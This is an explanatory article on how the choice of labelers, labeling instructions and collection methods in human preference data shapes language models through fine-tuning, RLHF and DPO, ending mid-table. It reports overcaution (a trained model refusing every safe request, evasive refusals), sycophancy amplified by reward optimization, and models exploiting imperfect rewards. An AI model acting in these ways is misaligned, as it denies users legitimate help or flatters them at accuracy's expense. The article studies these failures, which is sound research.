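# How the choice of labelers, tasks and collection methods in human training data shapes language models

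## How human examples and judgments train a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers build the model in two stages. In pretraining, they train the network on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, they train it further to answer questions and carry out requests, using material that people produce for this purpose: written answers, judgments between answers, and grading criteria. People paid to produce this material are called labelers. Laboratories often reach them through data vendors, companies that recruit and manage labelers and sell their work.

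A modest amount of such data can change a model a great deal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors. Labelers preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to those of the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A separate group of labelers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Their agreement matters because the first group came from the team whose work had trained the model, which would normally make its judgments suspect.

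Leading laboratories still buy human judgments. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through data work platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behavior. Laboratories have not made public how much of a current model's training depends on this work. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and says that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Much of the public detail about how this work is done therefore still comes from InstructGPT and Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), both of which are old for this field.

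### One prompt through the pipeline

Ouyang and colleagues illustrate what their customers asked for with the prompt "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". A pretrained model, which only continues text, may well respond with similar requests or the opening of a magazine article, because web pages contain those too.

A labeler writes a good answer to a prompt, and the prompt and answer together make a demonstration. Training on demonstrations is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For each token in the answer, the training program takes the probability the model gave to that token and computes its negative logarithm, which is near 0 when the probability is near 1 and large when the probability is tiny. The loss is the average of these values, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. The *Llama 2* team computed the loss only on the answer tokens, so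 that the model would learn to imitate answers and not prompts. The loss doesn't distinguish the substance of a demonstration from its style, so training pushes the model to imitate a labeler's facts, mistakes and habit of using numbered lists in the same way. InstructGPT's demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts, and Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations for Llama 2.

The model now tends to answer, and since its output is a set of probabilities, drawing from it twice gives two different answers. Suppose that answer A goes straight to five ideas, while answer B offers much the same ideas after a sentence of sympathy. A labeler reads both and picks one, and this recorded choice is called a preference comparison. For *Llama 2*, labelers wrote the prompt, chose between answers from two variants of the model, and marked how much better the chosen answer was. Meta collected over a million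 such comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Lambert gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

No laboratory can have a person judge every answer a model produces during training. Instead it trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what labelers would choose. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r. A formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model, connects these scores to choices:

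P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A and B have equal scores, labelers are equally likely to pick either. If A's score is higher by 1, they pick A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. The gap equals the logarithm of the odds that labelers pick A. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible.

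The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes answers to further prompts, and the reward model scores them. InstructGPT used 31,000 of these prompts, with no human labels. An algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a constraint, this can push the model toward text that scores well but reads badly, so the objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one.

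That objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state as follows:

new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(r / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to 1. The proof starts by rewriting the objective as β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence between the new model and q, where q is the right-hand side. The first term does not depend on the new model, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. So the objective is highest when the new model equals q.

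In this solution, the human judgments reweight answers the starting model could already give. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, however much labelers would have liked it. The smaller β is, the further the reward can move the model from its starting point.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to give the reward in terms of the two probabilities: r = β ln(new / starting) + β ln Z. When this goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, the Z terms cancel because both answers belong to the same prompt, leaving a loss on the language model itself. Training on each comparison raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, and does so more strongly when the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. A laboratory that moves from RLHF to DPO has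 a simpler training setup, but it still depends on the same comparisons and the same assumption about how people choose.

The reinforcement learning step also works with scores from other sources. In mathematics and programming, laboratories can check correctness automatically, for example with a proof checker or software tests. Where no such check exists, they can have answers graded against a rubric, a list of criteria for that prompt.

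### Who decides what

Several parties shape the data, and each has control over a different part of it.

- The laboratory decides which prompts to use, which models' answers to show, how strong β is, and what the labeling instructions ask for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, adds the choice of labelers, the test of whether their work is valid, and the rule for combining judgments that conflict.
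- The data vendor finds the labelers and assigns them to projects. According to Lambert, vendor and buyer agree on the instructions together, and work in demand, such as mathematics and coding, needs a place in the vendor's schedule weeks ahead.
- The labeler decides the wording of a demonstration or the winner of a comparison, and sometimes the prompt. Even detailed instructions leave room here. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to infer what the writer of a prompt had wanted, and to skip the prompt if that was very unclear.
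- The reviewer, usually a more experienced person, decides what enters the dataset. In Meta's process for *Llama 2*, a reviewer could approve a piece of work, edit it or reject it.
- The product user supplies prompts, often without thinking of it as data work. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions. Some products also ask users to pick between two answers or click a thumb up or down, and the laboratory decides whether those clicks go into training or only into evaluation.

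The formulas above show why the labeler's part can be important even though it looks like the smallest of these, a single click to choose between two texts.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

If labelers compare two answers to the career prompt that are otherwise equal and choose the one with the sentence of sympathy 55% of the time, they are close to indifferent. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a reward gap of ln(55/45) = 0.20.

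When β is 0.1, the solution multiplies the odds of a sympathetic opening by exp(0.20 / 0.1), which is about 7.4. If 10% of the starting model's answers opened this way, the odds rise from 1:9 to 7.4:9. The labelers' very slight preference for sympathetic openings therefore increases the share of answers that have one from 10% to about 45%.

The general rule is that training raises the labelers' odds to the power 1/β. At β = 1 it passes their tilt on as it is, and below that it magnifies the tilt. These are the shares that follow for a feature that starts in 10% of answers:

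| Labelers choose the feature | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% of the time | 11% | 20% | 36% |
| 55% of the time | 12% | 45% | 86% |
| 60% of the time | 14% | 87% | nearly 100% |

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a study of how to evaluate reward models, used a β this low, 0.05, in its main reinforcement learning runs. But the number means little by itself, because its effect depends on the scale of the reward. Meta used 0.005 and 0.01 for *Llama 2* after rescaling the rewards, so those values can't be compared directly with 0.05.

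The arithmetic is an illustration and a poor forecast. It isolates one feature, while real answers differ in many ways at once. If the sympathetic answers also tend to be vaguer, the labelers' dislike of vagueness can cancel the effect or reverse it. The arithmetic also assumes that training reaches the optimum, whereas the *Llama 2* team stopped PPO after 200 to 400 iterations, using tests on held-out prompts to decide when. Finally, it assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula describes the labelers and that the reward model has learned their preferences without error. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labelers whose data trained them 72.4% of the time, which is about as often as those labelers agreed with one another but leaves plenty of room for mistakes. Optimization can exploit such mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites work by Gao and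 colleagues, who found that optimizing a model hard against an imperfect reward can make its true performance worse.

Still, there is evidence that the mechanism operates in real reward models. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general form of the argument and apply it to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. They took factual questions in which the user leans toward a wrong answer, generated 64 responses that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then drew N responses from a language model and kept the highest-scoring one, a simple substitute for reinforcement learning. As N grew, agreement with the user's error became more common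 on the prompts where agreeing responses had the higher average score, and less common on the rest.

This result confirms the direction of the effect but does not test the exponential sizes in the table. It also starts from finished reward models, so the step from labelers' tastes to the reward gap rests on the mathematics. Equally important, optimization strengthened a preference for correcting the user just as it strengthened a preference for agreeing.

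One can infer that carelessness and shared bias among labelers affect rewards differently. Labelers who sometimes click at random pull every comparison toward 50–50, which shrinks all the reward gaps, including unwanted ones. A habit that most labelers share adds a reward gap, and collecting more comparisons from the same people measures that gap more precisely without removing it.

### Why the answers should come from the model in training

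The reward model learns from the answers labelers saw. As training changes the language model, it begins to write different kinds of answers, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. *Llama 2* reports that reward model accuracy can fall quickly in this situation. The team therefore collected comparisons in weekly batches and gathered new ones on the latest version of the model before each further round of tuning, through five successive versions.

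Judgments of answers from the model being trained, or from a closely related model, are called on-policy data ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model that acts). *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) limits the term to answers from the current model or a recent checkpoint (a copy saved earlier in training). Lambert also includes answers from other models in the same family, and acknowledges that the need for on-policy data is not well documented.

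Two recent experiments suggest that preference training works less well when the answers or the reward model are poorly matched to the language model being trained. *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO, first on its own answers and then on another model's, with everything else fixed. Its own answers brought improvements in 10 of 14 settings, while the other model's answers gave gains of at most 1.7 points over the baseline, and often none. *RewardBench 2* instead tested reward models, using 17 of them in PPO runs that all started from the same language model. Reasonably good ones raised the language model's average score from 54.1 to about 60. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different line of models or had learned from different prompts, even for some reward models that topped the benchmark.

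Training a model on its own answers does not always work best. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on several models, using either each model's own answers or a fixed set from other models, and measured how often a judge preferred the result to reference answers. Llama-3's win rate rose 9.5 points with its own answers and 3.1 with the fixed set. Zephyr, a weaker starting model, gained 5.6 points from its own answers and 12.7 from the fixed set. After one round on the fixed set, however, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own answers and only 3.0 from more of the fixed set. A third model, Phi-2, got slightly worse when it started on its own answers. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied answers early on and its own answers later. That seems fair, but a preference model made all the judgments in these runs, so the finding may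 not carry over unchanged to human labelers.

Comparisons that a laboratory bought for last year's model may fit this year's badly, and collecting fresh judgments throughout training means keeping labelers at work as the model changes. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes a cheaper compromise, in which developers generate one batch of answers before training and mix it with older data. Demonstrations mostly avoid this mismatch. Lambert explains that developers train a pretrained model on them directly, with a loss that does not contrast two of the model's own answers.

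## Deciding what labelers should judge and writing their instructions

Before a laboratory collects labels, it has to decide what they will mean. Suppose a user asks for a famous rap lyric that contains a slur, the model quotes it, and a labeler marks the answer as offensive. That label could mean that the answer breaks the laboratory's rules, that many people would take offense, or that the public doesn't want models to talk this way. A laboratory that wants to apply its own rules should choose different labelers and ask them a different question than one that wants to learn about public opinion.

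### What a label can stand for

Coyne calls these readings *extension*, *evidence* and *authority*. Under extension, labelers apply the designers' judgment to the many cases the designers have no time to judge. They should answer as the designers would, and the designers can freely overrule them. Under evidence, labelers know something the designers don't, either a fact, such as the right dose of a medicine, or what a community thinks. Designers who ignore these labels lose information. Under authority, labelers represent the public and have some right to decide, so their verdict gives the designers a reason to change the model even if the designers still disagree.

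Coyne argues that the choice affects most of the data collection:

| What the label is | Who should label | What to ask about | How to check labels | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers do | The designers' policy | Designers' own answers, agreement rate | Majority is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | What the labeler knows | Agreement rate | Majority is usually enough |
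| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know the community well | What others think | Neither of these checks | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative group | What the model should be allowed to do | Neither of these checks | Needs a moral argument |

Suppose ten labelers judge the quoted lyric and six of them object. If the laboratory wanted them to apply its own judgment, it would have asked a question like "Which best fits company policy?" When the policy allows quotation, the six are wrong, and the laboratory can correct them or stop using them. If the laboratory wanted evidence about the community, it would have asked whether most people would find the answer offensive. The finding is then that 60% of the labelers objected, and their disagreement doesn't indicate bad work. If the laboratory wanted to give labelers authority,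 it would have asked whether the system should be able to produce the answer at all. A six-to-four vote might settle that question, but this isn't obvious, since the people the slur targets may be a small minority of any representative group.

How a laboratory combines labels also changes what the reward model learns. Suppose the ten labelers compared the quoted line with a version that blanks out the slur, and six preferred the blanked version. If the laboratory keeps all ten choices, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of ln(6/4), or about 0.4. If it keeps only the majority's choice, the record is the same as if all ten had agreed.

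Coyne recommends treating offensiveness labels as evidence of a community's views, because what counts as offensive depends on those views. For tone, Coyne leans toward the designers' judgment, since a company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. Coyne treats whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy as a question for authority. A single answer can raise all of these questions, so Coyne would have laboratories collect separate labels for each quality, from different labelers where necessary. Coyne leaves open the problem of deciding how much each quality counts.

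Coyne's argument is philosophical, and Coyne did not test whether labelers answer differently when the question changes. Survey research that Coyne cites gives some reason to expect they would, because small changes in wording can shift people's answers substantially. The authority role seems the hardest to put into practice, because it requires random or representative selection and a company willing to treat the result as binding. A company could also describe its labelers as independent while selecting and correcting them to match its own views, which would make it look less responsible for the model than it is.

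### How four teams worded the task

Four research teams described their instructions in 2022 and 2023 in enough detail to compare them. The instructions differ mainly in how much they leave to the labeler's judgment and in what the labeler should do when two qualities conflict.

Ouyang and colleagues say they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences as researchers, so InstructGPT is a case of extension. They wrote the labelers' instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The instructions define "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" with examples. A helpful answer doesn't assume that "football" means American football, and a truthful answer to a question about why Hillary Clinton went to jail rejects the premise. When the qualities conflict, truthfulness and harmlessness usually come first. Labelers should prefer the more helpful answer only if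 it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not on a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice.

That ranking applied to the final evaluations. For the training data, Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness first, because doing otherwise meant deciding when a model should refuse, and they left those decisions for later work. The finished models usually did what users asked even when it could cause harm. When a prompt told them to be as biased as possible, they wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. These results are what one would expect from the training instructions, but the team did not train a second model under the other ranking to check.

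The team also stopped asking labelers whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because this required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. It asked narrower questions instead, such as whether an answer contains violent content or denigrates a protected class.

Coyne doubts that InstructGPT's instructions were clear about the labeler's role. Someone told to check that answers are helpful, truthful and harmless may not know whether to apply company policy, community standards or personal values. However, all 19 labelers who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. Each labeler could have found the task clear and still understood it differently from the others.

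Anthropic gave labelers much more discretion. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wanted to test a training method rather than define good behavior, so they mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller dataset with more checking. They told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers containing broken web links.

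The team collected data on helpfulness and harmlessness in separate conversations. In one task, workers asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the *more harmful* answer, and the conversation continued from that answer. For training, the answer they had not chosen counted as the better one. Reward models trained mainly on one dataset did much worse than chance on the other, which shows how directly the two judgments conflict. Reward models trained on a mixture of the two datasets learned to make both judgments.

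DeepMind took a narrower approach with Sparrow, a chatbot that Glaese and colleagues described in 2022. According to Coyne, labelers judged whether an answer broke specific rules, such as those against making threatening statements or offering financial advice. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that DeepMind collected more than 14,000 labeled conversations and trained a second reward model to detect rule violations. Labelers can tell more easily whether an answer gives financial advice than whether it is harmful, but a list of rules covers only the harms its writers thought to include.

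### Asking about help and harm separately

Labelers who give one overall verdict on an answer have to decide for themselves how to weigh its helpfulness against its harm. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) removed that decision in *Safe RLHF*. Their crowd workers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to financial crime, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a prompt asks how to become a serial killer, the worker ranks a detailed answer above a refusal for helpfulness and below it for harmlessness.

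The researchers trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and what they call a cost model C on the safety labels and harmlessness rankings. C is meant to be positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. Reinforcement learning then tries to maximize

average R − λ × (average C + d)

The researchers choose d, which sets how strict the limit on harm is. During training, the weight λ automatically rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. The laboratory therefore sets a number for the trade-off that each labeler would otherwise make privately.

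To test the effect of separating helpfulness from safety, Dai and colleagues had workers label the same first-round answers with a single overall preference. Workers agreed 61.65% of the time on the overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. When researchers inspected a tenth of the work, they approved at least 90% of the separate labels but less than 80% of the overall ones. This is fairly good evidence that separate questions produce more consistent labels, though consistency doesn't prove that the labels are right. Crowd workers could find the separation artificial and hard to grasp, so the team wrote two guides to explain it.

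The effect on the trained model is less certain. Training on the overall verdicts made the model noticeably more helpful, but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. Safe RLHF changed the training method as well as the labels, so we can't attribute the difference to the instructions alone. The same is true of the main result, a fall in harmful answers from 53.08% to 2.45% over three rounds, because the researchers also added prompts designed to attack the model from the second round on.

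### Hedging and evasion

InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a question had a fairly clear answer. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they told labelers to reward "epistemic humility", meaning honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. Labelers may have rewarded answers that merely sounded uncertain, and the reward model may have learned to do the same.

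Anthropic's assistant often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues attribute this to crowd workers having rewarded evasive answers. A reply like "I can't answer that" is harmless, so a worker who must pick the more harmless answer, and isn't told to value an explanation, has good reason to pick it.

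The paper leaves the exact cause less certain than this suggests. According to its main text, workers had chosen the more harmless response, which "likely" produced a lot of data favoring evasion. A footnote says they may instead have chosen the more *harmful* response at each step, which matches the procedure in the earlier paper. Bai, Jones and colleagues had already warned that such data was probably poor material for teaching good behavior. If every conversation continues from the worse answer, the dataset will contain few good replies to difficult requests. In both explanations, the problem came from how the laboratory set the task, but no experiment distinguished between them.

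Anthropic responded by having a language model, rather than people, compare answers for harmlessness using written principles. People continued to label helpfulness. The resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive" and usually explained its objections. The researchers also told crowd workers to prefer the answer that engages with the user when two answers are equally harmless. They used this new instruction only in tests comparing finished models, so it cannot explain why the new assistant behaved differently.

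The new instruction probably changed the scores, because an evasive reply that would have looked safe under the old question now counted against the model. Under the new instruction, the assistant trained on human harmlessness labels scored worse on harmlessness late in training, and the researchers suspect that it was becoming more evasive. Its lead over a model trained only to be helpful was also much smaller than in the earlier paper. The researchers had switched to different crowd workers and retrained the models, so the new wording may not explain the whole change.

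### A model that refused everything

More detailed instructions don't always solve the problem. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI had them and still got a worse result. Their labelers knew the safety policies and had worked on similar prompts for months. For each prompt, a labeler collected four answers and scored them from 1 to 7. If the prompt called for a refusal, a short and polite one earned a 7, a wordy one earned less, and an answer with forbidden content earned a 1.

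The first model trained on this data got a perfect safety score but refused every safe request in the test set. The researchers traced the problem to their instructions, which asked for diverse answers but didn't say how often the answers to a safe request should include a refusal for the labeler to score low. Only a third of the safe requests had such a refusal. Across the data, high-ranked refusals outnumbered low-ranked ones three to one, and the reward model learned to score a needless refusal almost as high as a helpful answer. The safety labels that caused this made up only about 1% of the reward model's data.

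The problem with that dataset was which answers the labelers saw, and every score could still have been correct. Instructions therefore have to cover the mix of answers as well as the standard for judging them. The fix supports this explanation, because the retrained model stopped refusing everything after the researchers replaced one of the weaker answers to each safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50.

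It remained overcautious, though. Members of the research team, who could not see which model had written an answer, judged the results:

| Safety training added to helpfulness data | Answers without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human labels, after the repair | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The last row is OpenAI's response to the problem. The researchers broke the policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user's request". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of an answer, and a weighted sum of those probabilities goes straight into the reward:

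total reward = reward model's score + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

A needless refusal therefore loses reward whenever it comes up in training, regardless of the balance of examples in a dataset. Changing a rule also takes effect at once, whereas changing labeling instructions can mean collecting the data again. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits behavior that can be broken into explicit rules and would be harder to use for something like essay quality.

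They also claim more broadly that vague instructions leave labelers to rely on personal biases and can produce models that are overcautious or judgmental. For example, one group of labelers favored answers to prompts about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. The evidence for overcaution is strong, although the overcaution in this case came from an unbalanced dataset and not from labelers' biases. The evidence for judgmental refusals is weak. In their tests on medium-sized models, human labels taught refusal style better than rules did. When requests called for a firm refusal, 94% of responses had the ideal form with human labels, against 77% with rule-based rewards.

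None of these laboratories trained two models on the same prompts and answers while changing only the wording of the labelers' instructions. The OpenAI repair comes closest to a controlled test, but it varied the mix of answers. Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how different instructions affect labels and models.

### Writing down the intended behavior

Labeling instructions usually put a broader policy into practice. In Mu and colleagues' experiments, one document defined categories of requests, and another specified the response to each category. A request to classify hateful text called for an answer, a request for help with a crime called for a brief refusal, and a request for suicide methods called for a refusal that acknowledged the user's distress. The researchers assumed that the relevant stakeholders had already agreed on these policies.

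The 2022 version of Anthropic's constitution was much looser. It had 16 principles for comparing answers, one of which was to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues argued that a short list is more transparent than the usual tens of thousands of labels, because nobody can read that many labels and summarize what a model learns from them. They also admitted choosing the principles ad hoc, for research. Mu and colleagues objected that an instruction such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the definition of harm to the model, and that a product needs detailed policies about what to refuse and in what style.

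Both sides have a point, and the disagreement applies to human labelers too. A broad principle is easy for outsiders to read and criticize, but its meaning depends mostly on whoever applies it. A detailed rule produces more consistent judgments but gives little guidance on cases its writers didn't foresee. Anthropic's researchers saw the limits of broad principles when overtrained models became harsh toward users or added stock reassurances. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers and thought this helped.

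OpenAI and Anthropic now publish long statements of how their models should behave, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's current constitution. Outsiders can use these documents to check whether a model behaves as its company says it should. The documents are less useful for working out what is in the training data, because the company still has to turn them into questions for labelers and choose the answers they will compare. The model that refused everything was a result of that step, even though the policy was to answer safe requests.

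## Choosing between subject experts and general workers

A laboratory can recruit crowd workers from a general pool, without proof that they know the subject, or pay more for expert labelers with verified training or experience. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and a labeler has to choose between a long, friendly answer that is wrong and a short one that is right. A pharmacist would probably pick the short answer, while a crowd worker might pick either.

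### What expertise could change

The most obvious benefit of expertise is that experts notice more errors. Suppose that labelers who notice the mistake about the medicines always choose the correct answer, and that labelers who miss it go by appearance and choose the correct, plainer answer only 40% of the time. If d is the share of labelers who notice, then

P(correct answer chosen) = d + 0.4 × (1 − d)

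When half the labelers notice the error, 70% choose the correct answer, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives that answer a reward advantage of 0.85. When only a tenth notice, 46% choose it, and the reward model learns to score the wrong answer slightly higher. The two answers score equally when one labeler in six notices. These numbers are invented, but they show that labelers who catch some errors can still train a reward model to prefer wrong answers if they miss most errors and share a preference for a feature that tends to accompany them.

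Experts may also reward different qualities than general workers do, even in answers that contain no errors. A programmer may want comments in the code, and a novelist may dislike a phrase that most readers enjoy. Whether a laboratory wants the expert's taste depends on what it decided the label should mean.

Experts can add knowledge, but how much depends on the task. An expert who writes a demonstration puts facts directly into the training data. One who writes grading criteria, as physicians have done for medical questions, can at least name the facts an answer needs. But a pharmacist who only compares two answers can't add a warning about a dangerous drug interaction that neither answer mentions.

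### Credentials, skill and care

A degree is evidence that a labeler knows a subject, but it is weaker evidence that they can apply labeling instructions consistently, and almost no evidence that they will fully read both answers they are asked to compare.

Workers' care can matter a lot even when the task needs no special knowledge. *Prompted LLMs as Chatbot Modules for Long Open-domain Conversation* (2023) describes hiring people on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, to talk to chatbots and rate them. Workers with the site's "Master" qualification, which depends on their record, wrote more fluent messages and gave fewer random answers. Workers without it often gave average scores of 99%, even though the chatbots plainly repeated and contradicted themselves.

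Expertise also doesn't make up for unclear instructions. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that judge answers about images, offered subject experts $250 an hour. With the first instructions, all three experts on an item agreed about whether an answer was correct only 61% of the time. Unanimous agreement rose to 75% after several improvements, including telling the experts to look for omissions as well as errors and to concentrate on major ones.

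A laboratory can therefore measure each person's work instead of relying on their credentials. *RE-PO* (2025), a training method that estimates how reliable each labeler is, includes a simple formula for what happens when a laboratory doesn't do this. If labelers A and B supply shares p_A and p_B of the data and are right with probabilities η_A and η_B, the model in effect learns from one labeler with reliability

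p_A × η_A + p_B × η_B

If four-fifths of the labels come from people who are right 90% of the time and the rest come from people who guess, 82% of the labels will be right on average. Finding the guessers would then help about as much as replacing everyone with somewhat better labelers. But finding them requires a record of who gave which label, and most pipelines take a majority vote and discard the labelers' identities before training, according to *REALM* (2026), which applies a similar idea to supervised fine-tuning.

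A compromise is to have experts set the standard and other people do most of the labeling. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a project that formed a group of "super-raters" from labelers who agreed closely with experts, and then gradually enlarged the group.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose labelers in 2022

OpenAI chose its roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors mainly for their judgment about sensitive text. Ouyang and colleagues found candidates through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and the data vendor Scale AI. They then scored the candidates on four criteria:

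- how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, for example because they were toxic, sexual or political
- how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings of answers
- how well they wrote answers to sensitive prompts, on a scale from 1 to 7
- which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about

The team looked for about 75% agreement on the first two and a score of 6 on the third, but treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively. This was a reasonable way to find people who would judge responses as the researchers would, but it wasn't designed to find people who could catch a wrong dose. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey, 17 had a university degree and none had a doctorate. The researchers generally told labelers to skip items that needed expertise they lacked, so difficult technical prompts may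 have received fewer labels.

The screened labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Labelers from the same vendors who took no screening test and produced no training data agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. These rates give no evidence that screening made labelers more consistent, although the two groups may have judged different answers.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether their reward models had learned the habits of particular people. They split the training labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, rotating through all five. Accuracy was 72.4% for labelers whose data was in the training set and 69.6% for the group left out. The small drop suggests that the reward models mostly learned preferences these labelers shared. But all five groups came from the same screened team, so the result may not hold for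 pharmacists or the general public. The unscreened group also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, which is somewhat broader evidence, although GPT-3 was easy to beat.

Anthropic chose workers by how they wrote. Bai and colleagues invited US-based MTurk workers with the Master qualification to talk to their models, and found that about 20 of them produced around 80% of the data. The researchers read samples of these workers' conversations, kept the workers whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied, and vetted Upwork freelancers in a similar way. They conjectured that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also judge answers well. Reading a few conversations was also easier than checking the labels.

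When the researchers did check the labels on about 320 comparisons afterwards, they agreed with the crowd workers only about 63% of the time. They considered this poor, though they suspected the sample was unusually difficult. The figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 72.6%, which measures agreement among labelers, not between labelers and researchers.

There is some evidence against selecting people by their writing. *Cicero* (2018), which presents a system where crowd workers argue about their answers, examined an earlier proposal to select workers who write complex justifications. Among workers who had completed training and passed a quiz, the complexity of a worker's writing had no significant correlation with their initial accuracy at identifying relationships stated in text. That task is quite different from judging a chatbot, but the result suggests that writing may be a poor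 guide once a laboratory has trained and tested people on the work itself.

In one of Anthropic's examples, the reward model scored a fluent but wrong explanation of US presidential elections much higher than an honest "I don't know". The explanation said that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs at least 250 votes, but there are 538 electors and a candidate needs 270 votes. We can't attribute this to the crowd workers alone, because the researchers wrote the misleading answer themselves and it probably didn't resemble the model-written text the reward model was trained on.

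### Experts and crowd workers judging the same answers

The evidence favors experts for judging factual accuracy, but it is limited. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), experts and crowd workers judged answers containing deliberate flaws. The study reports the results as Elo scores, a chess rating system in which the gap between two scores predicts how often one side wins. The crowd workers' accuracy ratings put short correct answers at 963 and short answers with several major factual errors at 955, which means they would choose the correct answer about 51% of the time. The experts were good at identifying the errors but missed some.

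On helpfulness, however, the experts had a stronger preference for long answers than the crowd workers did. Both groups had trouble noticing spelling and grammar mistakes. The paper puts these results under the heading "Stop Using Crowd-Sourced Annotators!", which seems too strong. A laboratory worried about long-winded models could have made the problem worse by using these experts.

Literary judgment is a different test because there is no error to find. Bai and colleagues reported that crowd workers preferred their model's answers to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, but cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from this. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the preferences of expert and general readers. The expert readers were 28 writers from leading US master of fine arts (MFA) programs,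 and the general readers were 516 college-educated people. The MFA writers and AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 well-known authors. Readers saw a human passage and an AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that was better written or closer to the author's style. The MFA writers never judged their own work.

In the first round, three AI models worked from instructions and sample passages. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors. They report odds ratios, where a number above 1 favors the AI. They divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds and makes preferences look more extreme than they are. The percentages below are the share of choices that went to the AI, calculated from those ratios.

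| Passages and question | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
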